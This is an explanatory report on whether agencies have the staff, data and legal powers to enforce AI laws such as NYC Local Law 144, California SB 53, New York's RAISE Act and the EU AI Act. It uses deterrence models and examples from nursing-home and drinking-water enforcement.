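# Administrative capacity and the enforcement of AI rules

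## What it takes to enforce an AI rule

Since 2021, legislatures in the United States and Europe have passed laws that make companies disclose how they build or use artificial intelligence, report dangerous incidents, and submit their systems to audits (structured checks against stated criteria that end in a written finding). Each law names an enforcing agency, a public body that checks compliance and seeks penalties. Four of these laws differ enough in design to be worth comparing: New York City's Local Law 144, on software that screens job applicants; California's SB 53 and New York State's RAISE Act, on the most capable general AI models; and the European Union's AI Act, which covers both kinds of technology and much else.

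The simplest of these duties falls on employers. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. The term covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and so substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. If a retailer in Queens ranks its applicants with such a tool without publishing an audit summary, it takes five steps to get from that omission to a fine.

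### From an empty web page to a penalty

The agency first has to find out whom the law covers. Local Law 144 creates no register of employers that use hiring software, and whether an employer needs an audit depends on how its managers use the score. DCWP's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on the score alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. A retailer that gives the software 40 percent of the weight and an interview 60 percent needs no audit, but with no audit posted, its website looks the same as that of a competitor in breach. Researchers use the term null compliance for cases like this, where the document is missing and outsiders cannot tell whether the firm broke the rule or was never covered by it. This step mostly requires data, in the form of lists of firms and the software they use, and a legal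 power to demand answers about internal practice.

The list of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, is much shorter. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) reserves its heaviest duties for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that roughly five to eight companies qualify. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires such companies to register and the state to publish their names. It is still hard for outsiders to tell which companies meet the definition, because the developer holds the information about how much computing a training run used. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and aim for ones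 that people other than the developer can verify.

Next, the agency needs information. Under Local Law 144, employers post the audit summary on their own websites, so DCWP must visit sites one at a time or wait for complaints, and an applicant who never received a notice has little reason to complain. This work takes staff time but no great skill. California instead has reports sent to the state. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes confidential incident reports and summaries of risk assessments through its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Such a system needs secure data storage and rules on who may open the files (SB 53 allows access only to personnel with a specific need to know), and it collects only what companies send.

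Skill begins to matter when an agency checks compliance. The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, the selection rate of one group divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In the worked example in the city's rule, 667 of 1,390 men pass the screen (48.0 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women do (47.0 percent), so the ratio for women is 0.979. An inspector can confirm in minutes that an employer has posted such a table, but confirming that the table is right is harder, as the city's own example shows. Its table by race counts 408 Hispanic or Latino applicants, of whom 204 pass, while its table by race and sex together counts 395, of whom 172 pass. Thirteen applicants of unknown sex could explain the difference in applicants, but they could not explain the difference of 32 in the number who pass. An inspector who reads only the ratios will not notice this inconsistency, and one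 who does notice it needs the auditor's data to find the cause. The rule sets no ratio that a tool must reach, so the agency does not have to judge how much disparity is too much. An agency overseeing frontier models does have to exercise judgment, because telling a sound assessment of catastrophic risk from a poor one takes people who could have carried out the assessment themselves.

The enforcer then has to prove the suspected violation. Against the retailer, DCWP must show that the firm used the tool on particular days, that the score carried enough weight, and that no valid audit existed. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) explains that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, and proving a violation depends on that power and on the time of investigators and lawyers. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and violations of that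 requirement are harder to prove because the evidence will usually be inside the company. The statute partly makes up for this by protecting employees responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. It also excuses false statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so showing that a statement was false is not enough to prove a violation.

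The last step is to impose a sanction. Local Law 144 allows up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a new violation. Thirty days of use would cost the retailer at most $500 + 29 × $1,500 = $44,000, before any penalties for missing notices, which the city counts separately. An administrative tribunal can impose these penalties, which costs the agency relatively little. Under the two state laws, only the Attorney General can seek the main penalties, and must do so in court. The office that receives an incident report therefore has to hand the matter to lawyers in another office, who have other cases and must learn the file.

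### Capacity, authority and will

Enforcement capacity is the staff, skills, money, data systems and legal powers that an agency has to make a rule effective. It is narrower than state capacity, which Pahlka (2024) defines in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* as "the ability of a government to achieve its policy goals". Legal authority is a statute's assignment of a subject to an agency, which entitles the agency to act. A legislature can grant this authority without providing any enforcement capacity.

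An agency can have the authority to enforce a rule but lack a usable power to do so. New York City's consumer law prohibits unconscionable trade practices and makes DCWP responsible for enforcing the prohibition. According to WilmerHale, however, the agency cannot challenge such a practice until it has completed a lengthy rulemaking. A bill introduced in the City Council on 12 November 2026 would give it a usable power.

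Political will is the willingness of the people who run and fund an agency to use its capacity to enforce a particular rule and to accept the conflict that follows. In December 2025 the State Comptroller found DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) attributes that finding in part to poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. These failures at the second and third steps could result from either too few staff or too little interest. Both changed in 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased the agency's budget and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive cases. If actions under Local Law 144 multiply in 2027, the count alone will not show whether the added resources or the new commissioner caused the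 increase.

### The binding constraint

An agency can be short of several things at once and needs to know which shortage to relieve first. The standard version of this question comes from *Growth Diagnostics* (2005), by the economists Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco. Advisers to poor countries tended to recommend long lists of reforms. *Growth Diagnostics* argues that no government can carry out everything on such a list, and that where many distortions interact, removing one may achieve nothing or even make matters worse. It proposes looking for the constraint whose removal would raise growth most. In its analysis, investors in Brazil had good projects but could not get affordable finance, while El Salvador had cheap finance but few worthwhile projects. Banking reform would therefore have helped Brazil but done little for El Salvador.

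Carried over to enforcement, a binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal would improve results most, while removing the others first would change little. The test is to relax one obstacle, hold the others fixed, and see whether results improve. An invented agency shows how it works. Each year the agency can check 200 employers, of whom one in five is in violation; it can prove 10 violations; and it can bring 30 cases before a tribunal. The number of sanctions is the smallest of three quantities:

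sanctions = min(0.2 × 200, 10, 30) = 10

Doubling the number of inspectors raises the first term from 40 to 80 but leaves sanctions at 10. Doubling the number of investigators and lawyers who build cases raises sanctions to 20. Quadrupling that team raises sanctions only to 30, because the tribunal then becomes the constraint.

The test has two weaknesses. If the agency could prove only 10 violations and the tribunal could hear only 10, relaxing either limit alone would change nothing, and the test would wrongly suggest that neither limit matters. The answer also depends on what counts as a result. Sanctions are easy to count, but Local Law 144 exists to get audits done and published, which an agency might achieve with letters and hardly any fines. No one can run the experiment cleanly either, as the 2026 changes at DCWP illustrate. Indirect signs can help. A pile of unread reports suggests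 a shortage of people who can check them, while finished investigations that never reach a tribunal suggest a lack of legal power or will.

### How mandates travel

A mandate is a duty that one level of government places on another, or on an agency, with or without money to carry it out. The US constitution limits how the federal government can do this. Congress once ordered local police chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers, but in *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court held that Congress could not compel state and local officers to administer a federal programme. The federal government therefore mostly uses inducements, such as attaching conditions to grants or giving a state the choice between running a programme to federal standards and letting a federal agency run it. States have much more freedom to impose duties on their cities and counties, and many federal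 duties reach a county office through a state department that has added its own requirements.

An unfunded mandate is a requirement imposed without the money to meet its cost. The federal Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 requires the Congressional Budget Office to estimate the cost of larger mandates before a vote, but does not forbid them. Since 1979, California's constitution has required the state to reimburse local governments for many of the new programmes it imposes on them.

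Funding is only part of what a law can lose between the legislature and the staff who carry it out. Pahlka, who writes about government's own use of technology, describes a federal security law that lets software teams choose from about three hundred controls. Officials at each level protect themselves by insisting on every control, so teams spend time on the checklist that they could spend testing the software. Her complaint that "telling an agency to do something doesn't help them do it" also applies to agencies that enforce rules on others. She argues that an agency cannot have unlimited priorities, even though legislatures can add mandates without limit.

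The AI laws differ in how they assign and fund the work of enforcement. SB 53 gives work to the Office of Emergency Services, the Department of Technology and the Attorney General, and bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It makes a planned public computing cluster conditional on an appropriation, but the reporting duties took effect regardless of funding. The RAISE Act charges large developers proportional shares of the cost of administering it. This makes it a funded mandate on paper, but hiring takes time. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment only in September 2026.

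Under the EU's AI Act, national market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems on the market, and the European Commission, through its AI Office, alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had eight of a possible 27 entries.

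### The four laws

The history of three of the four texts affects how to read them. Local Law 144 took effect on 1 January 2023, but the rule that defines its terms did not take effect until 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version the legislature first passed had penalties of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for repeated violations; the current text lowers these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

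The EU amended its law too, a change that White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026. The amendment mainly delays duties. High-risk uses such as hiring software were due to come under the Act's full duties on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that they now do so on 2 December 2027. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that transparency duties toward users kept their date of 2 August 2026. New bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, came into force on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU's fines and incident deadline in the table come from the original 2024 Act. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, like the retailer in Queens.

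| Law | Main duties | Who owes them | Enforcing agency | Deadlines | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates | Employers and employment agencies, as deployers | DCWP | Audit within the year before use; notice 10 business days before use | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for each later one; each day of use counts separately | 1 January 2023 (rule: 5 July 2023) |
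| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments | Frontier developers; framework and summaries from large ones only | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; summaries normally every three months | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
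| RAISE Act (New York State) | Similar to SB 53, plus registration and a share of the office's costs | Frontier developers; registration, framework and summaries from large ones only | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to register | 1 January 2027 |
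| AI Act (EU) | Prohibited practices; safety and documentation duties for high-risk systems; transparency; duties for general-purpose models | Providers and deployers of AI systems; providers of general-purpose models | National market surveillance authorities; AI Office for general-purpose models | Serious incidents with high-risk systems: 15 days, less for the gravest | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches | 1 August 2024, with duties applying in stages until 2028 |

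The two American state laws share a gap that the table does not show. Both require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death. But both allow the Attorney General to seek penalties only from large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and conceals such an incident breaks the law but owes no civil penalty under it, no matter how many investigators the state employs.

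## How few inspectors change a firm's incentive to comply

A firm that faces no penalty for breaking a rule has no financial reason to obey it. The force of a penalty depends on how likely the agency is to impose it. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice, in which people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

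For a firm that counts nothing but money, the model comes down to one inequality. The firm complies when

p × F > B

Here p is the detection probability, the chance that the agency notices and establishes the violation in a given period; F is the penalty; and B is what the firm saves by violating. Firms differ in B, so in the version of the model in *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), a survey of research on pollution rules, the compliance rate is the share of firms whose saving is below the expected penalty. An extra inspector changes the behaviour only of firms whose saving is close to the expected penalty, so if there are no such firms, hiring one does not change the compliance rate.

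### From staff to detection probability

Suppose an agency has S staff, each with H hours a year for reviews, and a review takes h hours. The agency can complete S × H / h reviews. If it picks at random among N covered firms, dividing by N gives the chance that a particular firm comes up. Reviews also miss things, so the result has to shrink by q, the share of violations that a review catches:

p = (S × H / h) / N × q

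A hypothetical city agency has 5 staff who each work 1,600 hours a year. A review takes 40 hours, so the agency completes 8,000 / 40 = 200 reviews a year. The law covers 20,000 employers. If every review catches every violation (q = 1), the yearly chance p of catching an employer that violates the law is 1 percent. An employer that saves $20,000 a year by skipping its bias audit then complies only if the penalty exceeds $20,000 / 0.01 = $2 million. If reviews catch only one violation in 17, the penalty must exceed $34 million. Figures in AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* suggest that New York City's own checks catch violations at roughly that rate.

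The actual maximum in New York is far lower. At Local Law 144's daily rates, an employer that used an unaudited tool for a full year would owe at most $546,500, excluding penalties for missing notices. At a detection probability of 1 percent, the expected penalty is $5,465, about a quarter of the saving. Raising the expected penalty to $20,000 would take 19 staff if reviews caught every violation and 312 if they caught one in 17. An agency whose reviews caught only one in 17 would gain much more from improving them than from hiring a few more people to do the same reviews. The assumption of random selection is also pessimistic, because good complaints would direct reviews toward violators.

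With ten frontier developers to oversee, the same five people have 800 hours for each, or twenty weeks of one person's full-time work. The agency can now review every firm every year, so p equals q, and q depends on whether the staff can recognise a poor risk assessment. Even if the agency detected every violation, a developer that cared only about money would still break the law whenever doing so saved more than the penalty, which SB 53 caps at $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to the penalty.

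Shortening reviews may not raise p. Cutting h from 40 hours to 20 doubles the number of reviews, but if q halves as a result, p does not change. Firms may also adapt to inspections. A factory, for example, can set up clean dummy areas for inspectors to sample. Heyes's model favours fewer, deeper reviews, because more frequent inspections encourage firms to make their operations harder to inspect, while more thorough inspections encourage them to choose transparent ones.

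### Why higher fines cannot simply replace staff

If only the product p × F matters, the cheapest policy is to employ almost no inspectors and set enormous fines, since inspection costs money and a fine only transfers it. Becker derived this result for offenders who are indifferent to risk. He also suggested that this logic creates steady political pressure to keep police budgets low and severely punish the few offenders who are caught, as English-speaking countries did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

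Legislatures rarely go that far with companies. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a training run with $100 million in computing costs, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million.

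Proportionality is one reason for such limits. The economist Winston Harrington, quoted by Heyes, warned that "severe but rarely used penalties might seem capricious and unfair". A $34 million fine for a missing web page would seem so, especially if 19,800 other employers went unexamined that year. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high. If they do, raising F lowers p.

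A firm also cannot pay more than it owns. For an employer with $1 million in assets, a $34 million fine is no more of a deterrent than a $2 million one, because either would take everything. With a 1 percent chance of being caught, the employer stands to lose $10,000 on average, which is still less than the $20,000 it saves by not complying. Large companies can put themselves in the same position, and Heyes cites evidence that some American corporations moved their environmentally risky work into subsidiaries with few assets.

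Larger fines also give firms more reason to contest enforcement. Heyes describes a model by Nowell and Shogren in which a company can spend money to do this, and a higher fine can increase illegal dumping. Managers who would have obeyed out of respect for the law may also react badly to threats. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental enforcement, cites research in which explicit threats and coercive enforcement styles reduced compliance.

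In Becker's own evidence, offence rates for seven major American felonies generally responded more to the probability of conviction than to the length of the sentence. This is weak support for spending on inspectors rather than relying on higher fines, because companies may not respond to penalties the way burglars do.

### Enforcement swamping

In the formula above, one employer's risk does not depend on what other employers do, because the agency spreads its reviews over compliant and non-compliant firms alike. But each violation it finds takes additional staff time for interviews, documents and a hearing. When staff time is limited, each additional violator lowers the risk for the others, an effect called enforcement swamping.

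Mark Kleiman gives a two-person example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009). Al and Bob can each comply at a cost of $10 or violate and risk a $15 penalty, and the authority can punish only one person per round. If Bob complies, Al is certain to be punished for violating, so he complies. If Bob violates, Al's risk falls to one half and his expected penalty to $7.50, so he violates too. When Al moves first, he foresees that Bob will copy him, and both violate. The authority then punishes one person every round without deterring anyone. If it could punish two, both would comply and it would punish nobody.

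The invented agency shows the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose that complaints reveal every violator at no cost, but staff can take only 100 cases a year through to the $546,500 penalty. If 1,000 employers violate, each faces a 10 percent risk and an expected penalty of $54,650, so complying, at $20,000, is cheaper. If 10,000 violate, the expected penalty falls to $5,465, and violating is cheaper. Complying is cheaper only while there are fewer than about 2,730 violators (100 × $546,500 / $20,000), so widespread compliance and widespread violation each sustain themselves.

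A new audit duty tends to start on the high-violation side of such a tipping point, since no employer has an audit until it buys one. If the agency hires its staff only after the law takes effect, it may need more people to bring violations down than to keep them down later. Kleiman infers that a temporary surge in capacity can have a lasting effect if it moves the group past the tipping point.

An agency may not need the surge. In the example, the authority can announce that if both violate, it will punish Al. Al then complies, and since Bob would now certainly be punished for violating, he complies too. The hiring-law agency could announce that it will pursue the 100 largest employers first and move down the list as they comply. This works only if employers believe the announcement and know where they stand in the order.

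However, Bond and Hagerty also found in *Preventing Crime Waves* (2010) that several stable outcomes, including a crime wave, arise naturally when an authority fixes its enforcement resources in advance. In their model, increasing those resources may worsen crime.

### When reporting oneself pays

An agency that cannot find violators can try to get them to come forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when they will. A violator can report and pay a reduced penalty r for certain, or keep quiet and face the full penalty s with probability p. Reporting pays if

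r ≤ p × s

If the agency sets r equal to p × s, violators expect to pay the same whether or not they report, so the rule deters as much as before. The agency saves the cost of examining everyone who reports, and violators who dislike risk no longer have to bear it.

The discount for confessing has to be very large when detection is unlikely. For the invented hiring-law agency, the expected penalty, p × s, is 1 percent of $546,500, so an employer would need a 99 percent reduction before confessing made financial sense. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real reductions are often modest even where the chance of punishment is well below one. They add that some violators underestimate their risk or do not know they have broken a rule, while others have good reason to think they are unlikely to be caught.

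Processing reports also takes staff time. Each violator who reports saves the agency p × c hours but adds (1 − p) × d hours, where p is the probability of an examination, c is the length of an examination, and d is the time needed to process a report and collect the payment. The second term covers people the agency would otherwise never have dealt with. If examinations take 40 hours and p is 1 percent, self-reporting saves time only if staff can process each case in less than about 24 minutes. The limit is much higher for a few large firms. If the agency would examine each of ten frontier developers with a probability of one half, at 800 hours each, self-reporting saves time as long as each report takes less than 800 hours to process. This assumes the report replaces the examination, but a report of a serious incident may instead lead to one.

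Penalties for the underlying failure can also discourage reporting. Heyes gives the example of oil tankers, where too heavy a penalty for a spill leads captains to keep quiet and hope nobody traces it to them, which delays the clean-up. The penalty for concealment has to be clearly heavier than the penalty for the spill, and the agency has to have some chance of discovering the concealment. If that chance, p, is zero, the expected penalty, p × s, is also zero, and a firm that cares only about money won't report anything that would cost it money.

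### The Harrington paradox

Many firms comply even though the inequality implies that they should not. This is usually called the Harrington paradox, after a 1988 article by Harrington. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, write that the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it observes, and that when it does, the expected penalties are small compared with the cost of compliance, but that firms still comply much of the time.

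Harrington's figures for Connecticut, as reported by Heyes, show how small the penalties could be. In an average year the state issued notices for 800 known violations and imposed penalties in 21 cases, averaging $221, or less than $6 per known violation. Compliance can still be very high. Shimshack and Ward reported that about 98 percent of plants met American limits on two kinds of water pollution in an average month.

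Harrington's own explanation is that agencies treat past violators differently. The agency sorts firms into a lenient group, which it inspects rarely and fines lightly, and a strict group, which it inspects often and fines heavily. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and a firm found in compliance in the strict group has a chance of moving back. A firm in the strict group therefore complies partly to avoid the fine and partly to return to the lenient group.

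Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea with 114 students. Firms in the lenient group faced a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars, while those in the strict group faced a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300. In one version, complying cost 200 per period. The expected fine in the strict group was only 0.5 × 300 = 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate. But a strict-group firm that was inspected and found compliant had a 90 percent chance of moving to the lenient group, and each period had a 90 percent chance of being followed by another. A firm that starts in the strict group and always violates expects to pay 1,500 in total. One that complies until it moves to the lenient group, and violates whenever it is there, expects to pay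 about 877. If the chance of moving is 10 percent, the second strategy costs about 1,737, more than always violating.

The students followed the predicted pattern loosely. When the chance of release was 90 percent, they complied 11 percent of the time in the lenient group and 63 percent in the strict group, while the model predicts 0 and 100. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, also showed that Harrington's result may fail when firms differ and the agency does not know their costs. Targeting also needs a reasonable rate of inspection. At 1 percent a year, an employer would wait a century on average for the review that might put it in the strict group.

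Heyes and Rickman offer a different explanation, which they call regulatory dealing. Suppose a firm must obey two rules, each costing $15 to follow, and the maximum fine for breaking either is $10. Punishing every violation won't make the firm comply, because it would rather pay $20 in fines than $30 to follow both rules. If the agency agrees to overlook one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm will spend $15 to obey that rule instead of paying $20 in fines. But the same deal reduces compliance if the firm would have followed both rules anyway. DCWP, which enforces consumer law as well as Local Law 144, could in principle make such deals, and they would look like neglect to an outsider.

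Firms may also comply for reasons other than fines. Cason and Gangadharan mention honesty, a wish for a good reputation, and the hope that regulators will adopt a higher standard that hurts competitors. Firms also act on the risk they perceive, which can change faster than the size of an agency's staff. In January 2026, DLA Piper told employers that investigations under Local Law 144 might become more frequent and encouraged them to list every hiring tool they use. Such advice may raise compliance before the city hires more inspectors.

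The paradox may also be smaller than it looks. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) examines enforcement data from Norway, where inspectors visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found. Firms often committed minor violations, which the authorities treated leniently, but rarely committed serious ones, which carried a credible threat of harsh punishment. Becker's model would predict roughly this pattern.

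Official compliance figures also deserve some suspicion. Heyes points out that agencies usually class a firm as compliant unless they have shown that it isn't. He cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that only 3 percent of the sources officially in full compliance with air pollution limits actually complied. An agency enforcing a hiring law would make the same error if it counted every employer it had never examined as compliant.

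## How local and state agencies carry out mandates they cannot staff

Inspectors with too much work do not pick firms at random or give each one the same attention, although a formula that turns staff hours into a detection probability assumes that they do both. The political scientist Michael Lipsky explained why in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion in how they do it. These workers face more demand than they have time for, and the law seldom specifies which work to leave undone, so they develop routines for rationing their effort. Lipsky argued that these routines become the policy that the public experiences. He also thought that demand for a public service tends to grow with the supply, in which case new staff may not shorten the queue.

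Auditors and researchers have measured the effects of such routines in several fields where American states and counties enforce rules. The fullest records cover nursing homes and drinking water.

### A fifteen-month deadline

About 15,000 American nursing homes, with roughly 1.2 million residents, must meet federal standards to receive money from Medicare and Medicaid, the two main public health-insurance programmes. The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) leaves most of the inspecting to state agencies. These agencies must inspect every home at least once every 15 months and keep the statewide average interval between inspections to 12 months or less. Each inspection team has up to five members, including at least one registered nurse.

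The federal government helps fund the mandate, paying all reasonable inspection costs for Medicare and 75 percent of those for Medicaid. But HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States' Use of Contract Surveyors* (2026), an audit by the federal health department's inspector general, puts the inspection budget at about $397 million a year from 2019 to 2022 and $407 million in 2023. That is less than half a percent of the $94 billion the two programmes paid nursing homes in 2022 (Bliss 2023). The work grew faster than the budget. The Senate Special Committee on Aging (2022) counted 71,000 inspections in response to complaints in 2018, up from 47,000 in 2011.

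Moralez's *Nursing Homes Lack Inspections, Put Residents at Risk* reports that an investigation by the Senate Special Committee on Aging found 32 state nursing home inspection agencies with at least a fifth of their inspector posts vacant, including nine with at least half vacant. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nursing home inspection staff troubles increasing* gives the highest vacancy rates as 83 percent in Kentucky, 80 percent in Alabama and 71 percent in Idaho. Nurses are especially hard to hire. Alabama's agency told the committee that it competes for them with hospitals, other state offices and the companies that sell inspection services to states. A state that hires one of those companies to clear its backlog may be paying for inspectors who used to work for the state.

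On 31 May 2021, after a year of the pandemic, 71 percent of nursing homes had gone at least 16 months without a standard inspection. By August 2022 about 30 percent were overdue. KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* (2026) found that 87 percent had a standard inspection between March 2025 and May 2026. The other 13 percent were overdue, including 3 percent with no inspection since before 2024. The regular budget hardly changed over this period, but Congress added about $100 million in pandemic funds and 25 states reported using contractors. Much of the improvement is also recovery from the pandemic.

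Some states are still far behind. *Auditor finds state nursing home inspections are often delayed* (Stainton, 2026) reports that New Jersey's state auditor found an average interval of 20 months between nursing home inspections in February 2026, and that more than a quarter of the homes had gone at least two years without one. The state has eight inspection teams, down from twelve. Inspecting its 350 homes every 20 months means 210 inspections a year, or about 26 per team. At that pace, twelve teams would complete 315 a year and reduce the average interval to 13.3 months, so restoring the lost teams would almost meet the federal average. The true gap is probably wider, because a company that helped with inspections lost its contract in June.

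### How Kentucky caught up

Kentucky had the highest vacancy rate in the Senate investigation, but by March 2026 it reported that no nursing home was overdue for inspection. In 2023 it ranked next to last in the country for keeping inspections current, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky is next to last in currency of nursing home inspections* (2023). Its health cabinet hired contractors to recruit nurses and do some of the inspections. It also created a career ladder for licensed practical nurses, who have less formal education than registered nurses, and sent inspectors first to homes with a history of serious citations or complaints. The cabinet's secretary, Eric Friedlander, told legislators he could not swear that the worst was over.

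The state auditor examined 190 inspections for fiscal year 2025 and found that 162 were late, some by as much as 51 months (WDRB, 2026). But the number of late inspections rises while an agency catches up, because an overdue home is counted only once an inspector visits. State officials said that by March 2026 all 268 homes had received inspections within the deadline.

The task suited a thinly staffed agency in some respects. Kentucky had a complete list of sites and a deadline that anyone could check, and it could hire trained contractors. The state auditor also kept raising the subject. The Kentucky Auditor's *Auditor Ball's Office Reveals More Problems Within Kentucky's Executive Branch Cabinets* (2026) credits the auditor's work for the progress, while the governor's office accused the auditor of playing political games. Because the state hired contractors while the auditor was pressing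 it, it is impossible to tell from the record which mattered more. The state might have assigned the contractors to another backlog if the auditor had not pressed it, but pressure alone would not have filled the empty posts.

Meeting the deadline is also weak evidence of the quality of the inspections. HHS OIG questioned 14 states that used contract inspectors and found weaknesses in the policies of all 14. States generally set experience and licence requirements in their contracts but relied on the contractors to check that their own people met them. CMS could not readily tell which inspections contractors had carried out, and said it lacked the staff and resources to oversee them. CMS also uses some of the same companies for the inspections that check the states' work.

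Virginia has moved more slowly. The Virginia Department of Health's *Nursing Home Oversight Plan* (2026) reports that the number of nursing homes overdue for inspection fell from about 214 in January 2026 to 170, with a target of 85 by January 2027. The state has cleared from its backlog every home last inspected in 2021 or 2022. Kentucky's rule of sending inspectors to the worst homes first probably protects more residents per visit, but it can leave a home that attracts little attention unvisited for years.

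### Violations missing from the water record

There are about ten times as many drinking water systems as nursing homes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets standards for more than 90 contaminants, and every state except Wyoming has taken on primary responsibility for enforcing them. Water systems test their water and report to the state, which sends EPA a list of violations every quarter.

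State drinking water programmes say they are badly short of staff. The Virginia Department of Health's *Drinking Water Compliance Report* (2026) cites a 2019 analysis by the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators, which found that the programmes had 4,121 full-time posts and needed 7,518. Mitchell Williams' *Association of State Drinking Water Administrators Testimony to US House of Representatives* reports that the association estimated a funding gap of $375 million in 2020, rising to $469 million by 2029. The association represents the programmes that would receive the money, so its figures deserve some caution.

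Estimates of how many staff an agency needs depend heavily on the method used, as in the case of Virginia's drinking-water office. The office has funding for 121 posts, of which about 15 percent are vacant on average, and 53 of its staff do technical field work for 2,818 water systems. The state compares its ratio of 53 systems per field worker with a national benchmark of 28 systems per employee, but the benchmark counts all of a programme's staff. Counted that way, Virginia has 23 systems per funded post, which is better than the benchmark. However, a consultant hired by EPA concluded in 2023 that the office needed 185 people, or one for every 15 systems. By that estimate, the office has about a third fewer funded posts than it needs.

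The staff visit each water system once every three years, the legal minimum, which the office says is too little for systems with weak finances or management. They have also begun looking for systems that never obtained a permit, by checking convenience stores and restaurants that apply for food permits. Every system they find adds to their workload, which gives an agency that wants to look well staffed a reason not to search.

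Nationally, EPA's *Providing Safe Drinking Water in America* lists at least one violation in 2023 at 40,982 of 148,541 water systems, or 28 percent. Some of the other 72 percent have clean records only because a report is missing. *Drinking Water* (2011), by GAO, the audit office of Congress, uses EPA's 2009 checks of 14 states. It estimates that those states failed to report or inaccurately reported 26 percent of violations that directly concern health, such as too much of a contaminant, and 84 percent of failures to test the water or report the results. Officials blamed poor training and guidance, and too little staff and money.

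EPA stopped these checks in 2010 for lack of funds. GAO recommended that it resume them, but EPA said in 2022 that it had no plans to do so because of its budget. The recommendation was still open in April 2026. The estimate of what is missing therefore rests on 17-year-old data from 14 states.

Missing tests can hide dangerous water, as EPA's *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2024) acknowledges. *Environmental justice and drinking water quality* found that 5.2 percent of very small systems and 1.8 percent of larger ones had no nitrate result over five years, although the rules require a test at least once a year. The paper also cites research by Balazs and Ray on very small systems in Fresno County, California, that had failed to test their water while under county oversight. When state officials investigated, they found contaminants above the legal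 limits.

The count of violations also depends on how hard each state looks for them. In a 2019 review, six states reported 68 percent of the health-based violations of the federal ground-water rule, which EPA took as a sign that state practices may play a key role. A diligent state can look worse than a negligent one. Trends are also hard to interpret. The number of community water systems with health-based violations fell by about 15 percent between 2017 and 2021, but the data cannot show how much of the fall came from cleaner water and how much from weaker reporting.

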